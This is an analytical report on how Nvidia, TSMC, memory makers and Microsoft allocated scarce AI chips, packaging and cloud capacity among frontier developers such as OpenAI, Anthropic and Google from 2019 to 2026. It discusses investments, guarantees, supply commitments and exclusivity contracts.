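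The surplus led to accusations that Nvidia had faked the earlier scarcity. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) described speculation that Nvidia had kept prices artificially high as its supply grew, and had financed small cloud providers to absorb the excess. Nvidia could also have ended up with unsold stock simply by setting its prices too high. Le Fil IA also carried a report that server makers expected the prices of Nvidia's AI chips to rise by about 17%. Even if it applied equally to all buyers, such an increase would hurt poorly funded developers more than rich ones.

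Tangermann also mentioned the AI critic Ed Zitron's claim that roughly half of the chips Nvidia has sold are sitting in warehouses. If Zitron is even partly right, Nvidia has often delivered chips to customers who had nowhere to plug them in, and it applies its readiness test less strictly than Huang suggested.

### Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Nvidia also owns stakes in developers that wait for its chips. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres for Nvidia's systems. By early 2026 the plan had become a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Patel put Nvidia's investment in Anthropic at up to $10 billion. Nvidia has also invested in xAI and in Mistral, a French developer.

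When the OpenAI letter raised questions about competition, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the company's investments would not affect supply to other customers and that it would make every customer a top priority, whether or not it owned a stake. Huang similarly told Patel, "when I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them." He explained that Nvidia started out as one of 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, with a design so wrong that anyone would have picked it as the most likely to fail. He concluded that a supplier should help either all the developers or none of them.

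Elsewhere in the interview, Huang suggested that investing in a developer is also a way to win its orders. He said his mistake in earlier years was not seeing that labs such as Anthropic needed billions from their suppliers, because venture capitalists would never put in that much. Google and Amazon did invest, and in return Anthropic used their computing. "I'm not going to make that same mistake again," he said. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* likewise traced Nvidia's dealmaking to Huang's focus on keeping demand for its chips strong.

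A stake in a lab could still affect who gets chips, especially in a shortage. Suppose Nvidia owns 4% of OpenAI and has a gross margin of 70%, the round figure Huang used with Patel. When chips are scarce, selling $1 billion of them to OpenAI instead of another lab costs Nvidia nothing, since both would pay the same price, and any rise in the value of its OpenAI shares is extra profit. When chips are plentiful, refusing the other lab's $1 billion order loses Nvidia about $700 million in gross profit, and OpenAI would have to become $17.5 billion more valuable to make up for it. So even a small stake can give Nvidia a reason to favor one lab when two want the same scarce chips, but it gives Nvidia little reason to refuse a sale it could otherwise make.

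### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest commitment to a single developer is a guarantee for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has leased it for 20 years. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) put Nvidia's support at up to $105 billion and the capacity at roughly 8 gigawatts, with the first 0.8 gigawatts due to be running by 2028. OpenAI (2026) expects construction to last until 2032.

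Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee covers the value of buildings leased to OpenAI. It is not a loan to OpenAI or a promise to pay its rent. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compared the arrangement to a car lease in which somebody promises what the car will be worth when the driver returns it. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell. Roughly, if Nvidia guaranteed a building at $10 billion and SB Energy could sell it for only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, though it might not be able to if it is insolvent.

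NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would be the exclusive provider of AI computing at the site and would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Hess (2026) described the deal as a swap of Nvidia's credit support for exclusive chip sales. Nvidia can still sell to OpenAI's competitors, so the exclusivity protects Nvidia's own sales more than OpenAI's lead.

The potential revenue explains why Nvidia would take the risk. DataCenterNews reported Nvidia's estimate that each generation of equipment at the site could include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a 70% margin, even the lower figure gives a gross profit of $105 billion, which equals the most Nvidia could lose on the guarantee. But Nvidia would be least likely to earn that profit if it had to pay on the guarantee, because OpenAI would have defaulted and would not be buying new GPUs. Euronext quoted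 Huang as denying that the deal was circular financing, in which a supplier's money comes back to it as orders. Nvidia is not giving OpenAI cash to spend on GPUs, but its guarantee helps to get buildings built that will hold only Nvidia's chips.

For OpenAI, the guarantee solves the problem that Lab A had in the two-lab example. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* treats land, power and buildings as resources to secure in advance, much as Nvidia already reserves chip-making capacity. A developer with a finished building can accept its chips the day they are made, while one still waiting for a power connection may lose its turn. Even if Nvidia's queue is fair, its guarantees help decide which developers are ready when their turn comes.

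### How far Nvidia leans toward OpenAI

OpenAI has received more publicly known help from Nvidia than any other frontier developer. Nvidia has invested three times as much in OpenAI as in Anthropic, and no competitor has announced a guarantee on the scale of the Ohio guarantee. Tech Times also named OpenAI as an early customer for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with deliveries due in autumn 2026. This matters less than it would if other labs had to wait, because OpenAI's competitors could rent Vera Rubin too. Nvidia had said in January that eight cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would be among the first to offer it that year.

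Nvidia has also repeatedly given OpenAI less than it first discussed. The letter of intent for up to $100 billion became a $30 billion investment. In July 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported talks on a $250 billion guarantee plus $350 billion in chip financing. The guarantee Nvidia signed in August covered $105 billion, and Dina reported that Nvidia scaled it back after Kress became skeptical. Nvidia would probably not have bargained this way if it were set on making OpenAI the winner. When Huang threatened to give the neoclouds' chips to someone else, he named Musk, whose xAI competes with OpenAI.

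Nvidia's interest in having many buyers explains its record better than neutrality does. It joined 129 venture deals in a year, up from 49 in 2023, whereas a neutral supplier could have sold chips at a posted price and left the financing to banks. Much of Nvidia's money went to companies that would buy its GPUs but could not pay for enough of them alone. It also invested in Anthropic, probably because Anthropic relied heavily on other companies' chips. Nvidia has apparently cared much less about which developer is ahead than about whose chips developers use.

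This has probably narrowed the gap between developers so far. Neoclouds gave labs without their own data centres more places to rent GPUs, and Nvidia has not publicly refused to sell to any American frontier developer. The Ohio campus could widen the gap after 2028, especially if chips are scarce again when it opens and other labs are still waiting for power. In December 2026 Nvidia would have found it hard to hold a lab back by slowing deliveries to it, because servers were unsold, rental prices were falling, and the lab could have rented the same GPUs from a cloud company that had too many.

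## TSMC, chip packaging and memory

A developer that wants to depend less on Nvidia can buy AMD's GPUs, rent Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, or design its own chip, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño. TSMC manufactures nearly all of these as well, so a developer that leaves Nvidia still competes with Nvidia for space in the same factories. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in October 2026 that almost every AI company works with TSMC, according to the Chinese news report *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip-making project, Terafab, but they are also discussing a partnership with TSMC, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to run the factory.

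### From wafer to accelerator

TSMC prints circuits on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. Its most important manufacturing process for AI in 2026 is N3, the "3-nanometre" generation. Nvidia uses N3 for its Vera Rubin GPUs, and Google and Amazon use it for their newest accelerators. A lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, which limits the size of a single die. Roughly 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and each Rubin GPU uses two.

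Memory makers build HBM by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically. In CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") packaging, which it used for the H100, TSMC joins these stacks to the processor dies and then mounts the result on a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the server. According to Silicon Wire's *Chips & Architecture*, a Rubin GPU has eight memory stacks, so a rack of 72 GPUs needs 576.

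The scarcest input limits output. For a chip like Rubin:

finished accelerators = the smallest of (dies ÷ 2), packages, and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose the industry can make 2.4 million good dies, 1 million packages and 8.8 million memory stacks in one quarter. It has enough dies for 1.2 million accelerators and enough memory for 1.1 million, but packaging limits output to 1 million. If one company reserves 100,000 more packages, its competitors finish 100,000 fewer accelerators, even if they receive every die and memory stack they ordered.

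Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the size of a single lithography exposure and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that size, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. A wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size or five of the largest, and fewer in practice because rectangles don't fill a circle. TSMC could therefore double the number of wafers it packages without doubling the number of accelerators.

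### How the shortage moved

In 2023 and 2024, packaging was the main limit on Nvidia's output. In April 2026, Huang told Patel that the industry had "swarmed" the problem for two years and doubled CoWoS packaging capacity several times. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* agreed that the constraint had moved, reporting that cloud companies would spend even more if factories could make enough advanced processors and memory. It ranked TSMC's N3 process among the biggest constraints, if not the biggest.

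TSMC does not publish how many N3 wafers it makes. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the number by dividing TSMC's N3 revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer, though it noted that customers may pay different prices. Its estimates rose from 244,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2025 to 400,000 in the fourth, and are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

AI chips are replacing phone and computer chips on TSMC's N3 process. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would use 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That shift would give AI 43% more wafers even if TSMC added no N3 capacity. Displacing every remaining customer after 2027 would add only another 16%, so growth beyond that has to come from new factories or newer processes.

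TSMC is adding an N3 plant in Tainan, due to start mass production in the first half of 2028, and has brought its second Arizona plant forward to the third quarter of 2027. It expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the same earnings call.

### How TSMC divides its capacity

TSMC has never published a formula for allocating its capacity. According to its annual reports, it makes only chips designed by other companies and sells none under its own name, so that it does not compete with its customers. It therefore lacks the strongest motive for foreclosure, which is having a product of its own to favor. It does refuse some customers on legal grounds, notably Huawei. Its two largest customers, which the annual reports do not name, accounted for 22% and 12% of revenue in 2024, and analysts took them to be Apple and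 Nvidia.

On earnings calls, TSMC's executives talk mostly about how much capacity to build. In October 2026 they said that they look at cloud companies' spending, finances, data-centre construction and power supply, and that they had sent a team to the United States to check power and building sites. They concluded that demand still exceeded supply. 박 does not report that TSMC uses a similar test to divide capacity among customers. If TSMC applies one, it would favor companies with strong finances and finished buildings, much as Nvidia's rule about readiness does.

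In mid-2025, the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would need about 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, or 60% of the total, compared with 15% for Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, and 11% for AMD. Estimates for 2025 also gave Nvidia about 60%. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* later put Nvidia's 2026 allocation at about 650,000 wafers, roughly half of a larger total. The larger total implies an average of about 108,000 wafers a month for all customers, which is plausible if TSMC reaches its target of 140,000 a month by the end of 2026. Under these two estimates, all other AI chip designers together would get between 40% and 50% of the packaging.

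TSMC could use its position more aggressively. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly. Wei said on the October call that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. That aim gives TSMC a reason to keep serving every customer, since any it turns away might help Samsung or Intel catch up. But Wei's statement also suggests that developers will not soon have a second foundry to bargain with.

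### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia secures its share by promising to buy wafers, memory and packaging years in advance. Its commitments for supply and capacity have grown almost eightfold in a year:

| End of quarter | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The jump in the quarter to July came largely from memory, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026). Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of about 75% in the quarter to October, so the goods it sold cost it roughly $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of costs, though the period will be shorter if sales grow as fast as Nvidia expects. Finance chief Kress said in August that the largest commitments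 fall in the first three years, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that by November, supply agreements ran to the end of the decade.

Much larger totals have also circulated. On 16 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argued that Nvidia's buying denied its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. But the word "guarantees" is misleading, because most of the money in such totals is for things Nvidia has agreed to buy. The totals differ mainly in what they include:

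- In August, Nvidia had $279 billion in supply commitments, $29 billion in cloud agreements and up to $105 billion in support for OpenAI's Ohio campus, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. It also had leases and investments. An analyst on the earnings call that month added up the commitments and got about $500 billion.
- Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, got $581 billion from the same results by including $101 billion of shares that Nvidia owned in AI start-ups and cloud companies.
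- In November, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put commitments to suppliers and customers together at $540 billion, of which $390 billion was for supply.

Only the supply commitments can keep components from competitors, and much of their growth has been for memory rather than TSMC's wafers. The *Tom's Hardware* article also cited SemiAnalysis's claim that supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, but Nvidia's published figures rose by $160 billion in the quarter to July and $111 billion in the next.

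In October 2026, Nvidia went further and agreed to help pay for new factories. It announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, which are to provide extra capacity from 2027 through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). They include Ibiden and Unimicron, which make substrates, and Amkor, which packages and tests chips. Such deals harm competitors less than reservations of existing capacity do. If a supplier can make 100 substrates and Nvidia reserves 60, competitors have 40 left, but if Nvidia pays for the capacity to make 60 more and takes only those, competitors still have the original 100. They lose out only if the new plant uses scarce equipment or workers that would otherwise have served them.

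### Favoritism without intent

Even if TSMC treated every customer alike and gave capacity to whoever committed to it earliest, Nvidia would still get more than its competitors, partly because it has more money. It has to pay little of that money in advance. According to a summary of its filing in *Primary documents*, Nvidia had prepaid $3.5 billion on supply agreements in October 2025. That was about 7% of its $50.3 billion in commitments at the time, so suppliers were mostly relying on its promise to buy. A start-up could not credibly make the same promise, even if it could prepay 7%.

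Nvidia's other advantage is that it has many customers. A developer that designs its own chip might have to reserve capacity two years ahead, when it is equally likely to need 50,000 or 150,000 chips. If it reserves 80,000, it has a 50% chance of being left with 30,000 that it cannot use. If Nvidia sells to ten such developers, whose needs vary independently, and reserves the same number per developer, 800,000 in total, it has only about a 5% chance of having any left over, because at least eight of the ten would have to need the smaller amount.

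Huang similarly told Patel that suppliers invest for Nvidia and not for others because they know it can buy their output and sell it to its own customers. But pooling fails when all customers cut back at once or a government closes a market. In early 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, after the United States required licences to export its H20 chip to China.

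Memory makers appear to prefer Nvidia for similar reasons. They treat it as "Very Very Preferred", according to SemiAnalysis, as cited in index.vn's *DRAM memory costs to reach 30 percent of hyperscaler capex by 2026*. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30 percent of hyperscaler spending this year* reports that AMD buys far less and is more exposed to rising memory prices. The effect is to favor Nvidia, whether or not the suppliers intend it.

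Suppliers that give Nvidia priority are favoring a chip designer that sells to almost every frontier developer, so OpenAI, Meta and xAI all benefit. The priority hurts developers that use other chips, chiefly Google and Anthropic, and any developer trying to launch its own chip. Advance booking therefore has little effect on the gaps among Nvidia's customers, but it makes it harder for them to switch to other chips.

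Google is better placed than most to compete with Nvidia for supply, because it can make large commitments too. Cloud companies have signed two-year memory contracts that run into 2028, according to Borecraft's *Cloud giants have pre-booked the memory market into 2028*. Developers that use other chips have also reached the frontier despite Nvidia's priority with suppliers. Patel pointed out in April 2026 that arguably two of the three best models, Claude and Gemini, were trained on TPUs.

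### Did packaging hold back Google's TPUs?

Silicon Wire, a small newsletter, reported that Google cut its 2026 production target from 4 million TPUs to 3 million after Nvidia secured more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity through 2027. This is the most specific claim of harm, but neither Google nor TSMC appears to have confirmed it. A packaging shortage at Google is believable because the reported figure for Nvidia's share is close to the other estimates.

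The cause is less certain. N3 wafers and memory were also short in 2026, and if Google lacked either, extra packaging would not have let it produce more TPUs. Google may also have hoped for 4 million without ever having a firm allocation. If the report is right, the loss was a quarter of planned output, which would have hurt Google and the companies that rent TPUs, including Anthropic. It would be the clearest known case of one buyer's capacity reservations limiting a frontier developer, though it would not show that Nvidia or TSMC intended that result.

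### OpenAI's memory agreements

OpenAI also made advance commitments in October 2025, when it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centres, with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month. News reports compared this to around 40% of the world's output of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM and in ordinary computers. No other developer had announced anything similar.

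Memory prices rose sharply over the following months. Borecraft cites TrendForce figures showing that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, with a further rise of 58% to 63% forecast for the second. Together, those increases would triple the price in half a year. By August, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory", and Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of its fiscal year.

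OpenAI probably contributed to this, but the letters alone cannot explain it. They set a target for future production and did not oblige OpenAI to buy. Some of the memory would have reached OpenAI anyway, inside GPUs for which Nvidia had already bought it. Meanwhile, all three memory makers were moving production toward HBM, which Micron says takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. The cloud companies were signing long contracts, and Nvidia's commitments grew by far more than OpenAI's letters could account for.

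The letters may have had more effect by frightening other buyers. A buyer that hears one company might take two-fifths of the world's memory has good reason to sign a long contract immediately, which leaves less for the next buyer. Developers that rent finished accelerators would then face higher prices or longer waits, even though they never buy memory themselves.

### How long the shortage could last

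Huang told Patel that no bottleneck lasts longer than two or three years. He argued that suppliers only need to see that the demand is real, and that "once you can build one, you can build ten". TSMC greatly expanded its packaging capacity in about two years, which supports his argument. The new Tainan plant also fits his timeline.

Patel objected that logic and memory both depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and asked how the industry could double the number of these machines every year. ASML, the only company that makes them, sold 44 in 2024. Each one needs mirrors and other parts that few companies can make, so ASML cannot expand production just by adding another building. Huang replied that if he could convince TSMC, ASML would be convinced too. Patel said that other guests had told him the opposite, and that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge. TSMC does not plan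 to use ASML's next generation of machines, High-NA, until 2030, so for several years it will have to expand mainly with the current kind.

The argument for a long memory shortage depends on contracts as well as machines. High prices normally lead to new factories, which ease shortages when they open. Borecraft argues that long-term agreements disrupt this process because buyers have claimed much of the output before the factories reach full production. Even if Huang is right that total supply will catch up within three years, a developer without a contract could still find nothing for sale. Nvidia said in August that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028.

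Even on Huang's timetable, a bottleneck lasts several times longer than the few months that separate leading developers. Competitors may release two or more generations of models before new factories can supply a developer that missed out on capacity. Bottlenecks can also overlap or follow one another, as when shortages of processors and memory followed the shortage of packaging.

Weaker demand could end the shortage sooner. TSMC saw no sign of weaker demand in October 2026, though Nvidia reportedly already had more wafers and memory than it needed. If Nvidia cancels some of its orders, Google, Amazon and AMD could get capacity they had expected to wait years for. If it keeps the orders and leaves components unused, its competitors will still be short of parts after its own customers have enough chips.

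## Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Most frontier developers rent at least some of their accelerators, so after Nvidia and TSMC ration their output, cloud companies ration the chips again among their own customers. Starting in 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI, built supercomputers for it and became the only cloud company it could use. This is the clearest case of a supplier choosing one AI developer. The arrangement held in full for five and a half years, and then the two companies ended it in three steps.

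### How Microsoft came to choose OpenAI

In its first years, OpenAI changed clouds when it found a better offer. According to court documents reviewed by the news site GeekWire, it began on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sold it $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, and OpenAI moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A year later OpenAI wanted 10,000 GPU servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the cost a "non-starter", so OpenAI went to Google.

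Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained in early 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He was describing the kind of open market that the shared-supplier explanation relies on.

By June 2019 Scott had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and "got very, very worried". He and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead, but Nadella and Scott prevailed.

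### The contract, stage by stage

The contract restricted where OpenAI could get computing power and where it could sell its models. Microsoft gave up the first restriction before the second.

| From | Where OpenAI could get computing | Where OpenAI could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | Microsoft was its "preferred partner" for sales |
| January 2023 | Azure only | Directly or through Microsoft, with everything running on Azure |
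| January 2025 | Azure, or elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | API still exclusive to Azure |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | API still exclusive to Azure, most other products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Azure as its primary cloud | Any cloud, with products normally reaching Azure first |

OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) said the two companies would build new supercomputing technology together. Microsoft also supplied 85% of the money from OpenAI's limited partners. GeekWire reported that this share gave Microsoft an effective veto over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure.

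In January 2023 the companies extended the deal. OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Azure would remain the exclusive cloud for all its research, products and API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Microsoft invested $10 billion. It had also invested up to $2 billion in 2021, which neither company disclosed at the time.

Two years later, Microsoft (2025) replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft turned the business down. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. According to GeekWire, the change allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. But a right of first refusal can still deter other sellers, because a cloud company might spend months planning a data centre for OpenAI and then lose the order to Microsoft.

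In October 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A large funding round led by SoftBank depended on the change, so Microsoft had a strong bargaining position. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with AWS.

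The API was to stay on Azure until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Previously, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring AGI, but an independent panel would now have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, which suggests that the earlier contract had restricted Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

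On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support the capabilities they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a cap, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI.

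### What exclusivity bought each side

OpenAI got about $13 billion and cheap computing from Microsoft. According to Quartz (2026), Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had given OpenAI reduced prices early on, partly in the hope of publicity. OpenAI also got machines it probably could not have rented elsewhere. In a 2023 account of the partnership, Microsoft described supercomputers "designed and dedicated" for OpenAI's training, with thousands of Nvidia GPUs on one very fast network.

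During training, each GPU does part of a calculation, and then all of them exchange results before any can start the next part, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Thousands of spare GPUs in scattered data centres are therefore much less useful to a developer than the same number in one well-connected cluster. Microsoft's engineers had to learn how to run clusters larger than the makers of the GPUs and network equipment had ever tested.

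By 2023 Microsoft was offering customers other than OpenAI what Eric Boyd, one of its vice presidents, called "the same style of infrastructure". The published terms protected Microsoft's sales by barring OpenAI from buying computing elsewhere, but they did not protect OpenAI's lead, because they did not stop Microsoft from selling computing to OpenAI's competitors.

For Microsoft, the main attraction was future sales. Amy Hood, its finance chief, predicted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed the return on the investment. By early 2023, Microsoft's planning documents had a target of $92 billion for that return, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Its stake was worth more than that by October 2025. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue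 in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

Microsoft could also use OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and Azure was the only major cloud that could offer the models to other businesses.

The arrangement made the two companies dependent on each other. In 2022, Altman told OpenAI's staff that they had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, according to testimony by Mira Murati, then a senior executive there. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. Microsoft could therefore influence how much effort OpenAI put into products, as well as how much computing it had.

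The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* describes an April 2022 email in which Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella worried that OpenAI would become the next Microsoft, and Microsoft the next IBM. A cloud company that runs another firm's AI models could lose most of the profit to that firm, as IBM did with the PC.

### Who got the scarce GPUs

OpenAI was short of computing power even with Microsoft's support. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Altman texted Nadella that OpenAI was "so out of capacity". About two weeks later he wrote that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. In May he told Congress it would be better if fewer people used ChatGPT, according to Magzter's *THE AI BOOM RUNS ON CHIPS BUT THEIR SUPPLY TRAILS DEMAND*. That month he told developers in London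 that the chip shortage was holding back OpenAI's plans, according to a leaked account described in Kahn's *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (2023).

Microsoft was short of GPUs too. In March 2023, The Information reported that it was rationing them among teams working on other AI tools to keep enough for Bing's new chatbot and its upcoming Office features, both of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. At least one Azure customer faced a long wait to use OpenAI's models. The Information separately found that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting GPUs to internal teams or bigger customers, which left start-ups to compete for the rest at higher prices.

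Hood gave the fullest account of Microsoft's priorities for allocating GPUs on the company's January 2026 earnings call. She said Microsoft first covers growing use of its own applications, chiefly the Copilot assistants for office work and programming. It then supplies its own researchers and product developers, and Azure customers get the remainder. Azure's revenue had grown 39% in the quarter being reported, and Hood said growth would have been over 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous six months.

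When GPUs are scarce, the customers who get whatever is left over bear most of the shortage. Suppose Microsoft expects 100,000 GPUs in a quarter and plans to give 30,000 to its applications and 20,000 to its researchers. OpenAI has contracted for 25,000, which leaves 25,000 for other Azure customers. If only 80,000 arrive, and Microsoft protects its own teams and honors OpenAI's contract, the other customers get 5,000, or 80% less than planned, even though Microsoft's total supply fell only 20% short.

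Hood told investors that Microsoft's GPU contracts with some of its largest customers cover the chips' whole useful life. A large developer like OpenAI is much better protected by such a contract than a start-up that rents by the month. OpenAI also gained indirectly when Microsoft gave its own applications priority for GPUs, because many of those applications used OpenAI's models. But OpenAI could not use those GPUs to train its next model. Neither company has published how many GPUs OpenAI received during the worst of the 2023 shortage, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft put OpenAI's research ahead of its own products.

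### OpenAI's lead after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no competitor released a model that clearly matched it for eleven or twelve months. In February 2024, Google released Gemini Ultra, which it presented as equal to or better than GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March, and within weeks the model overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. OpenAI's lead in development may have been longer, because it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months testing it before release.

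Google, Anthropic and Meta caught up with OpenAI without Azure, while OpenAI still had to get its computing through Microsoft. Google trained Gemini on its own TPUs, Anthropic used Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Meta followed with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The contract was first loosened about ten months after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, so the lapse of exclusivity cannot have ended OpenAI's lead. By April 2026, one analyst quoted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) thought that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI was clearly leading, and another called Anthropic "arguably" the leader.

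OpenAI's one-year lead was long by the industry's standards, and Microsoft surely deserves some of the credit, since GPT-4 needed a huge cluster and Microsoft built one. But OpenAI got the cluster, the money and the discounts in the same deal as the exclusivity clause. An investor that put in $13 billion and left OpenAI free to rent computing from any provider might have helped it just as much.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI because Scott and Nadella already liked its research. Five months before the 2019 deal, OpenAI had published GPT-2, an early language model that attracted wide attention. OpenAI might therefore have led for a while with any rich supplier.

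There is also no good comparison for measuring the effect of Microsoft's support. It would have to be a similar developer that rented computing with no special backing, but Google supplied itself, Meta had enormous profits to spend on GPUs, and Anthropic was backed by Amazon and Google. The race after GPT-4 was mostly between developers that each had at least one very rich backer, so it is weak evidence of how a developer without one would have done.

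Exclusivity may have shortened OpenAI's lead. In 2023 OpenAI had more users than it could serve and could not rent more GPUs from AWS or Google. But those clouds were also short of GPUs, so the restriction may have done little harm. The evidence is consistent with exclusivity having either helped OpenAI a little or hurt it.

### Why the arrangement came apart

OpenAI came to need more computing capacity than one supplier was willing to build. Stargate's backers planned to spend $500 billion over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. Microsoft's budget for AI data centres was about $80 billion in the fiscal year of Stargate's announcement. OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that using several providers gave it "resilience and, critically, compute certainty".

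Microsoft had its own reasons to let some of this business go. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, Nadella told investors in October 2025 that he felt better the day after each time Microsoft turned down some business, and that the company had to fund its own research and models. By the end of December, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of orders, or roughly $280 billion, and an analyst on the January call told Hood that everyone was concerned about this exposure. Microsoft was also short of capacity for its own services. Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* that it turned to AWS in June 2026 for extra capacity for GitHub, its software-development site.

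The restriction on sales lasted longer and became a growing problem for OpenAI. Many businesses keep their data on AWS or Google Cloud and prefer to run AI models there. OpenAI could not offer its API on those clouds, while Anthropic could offer Claude. In February 2026, as part of a deal in which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, AWS became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action. The April amendment removed the conflict. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

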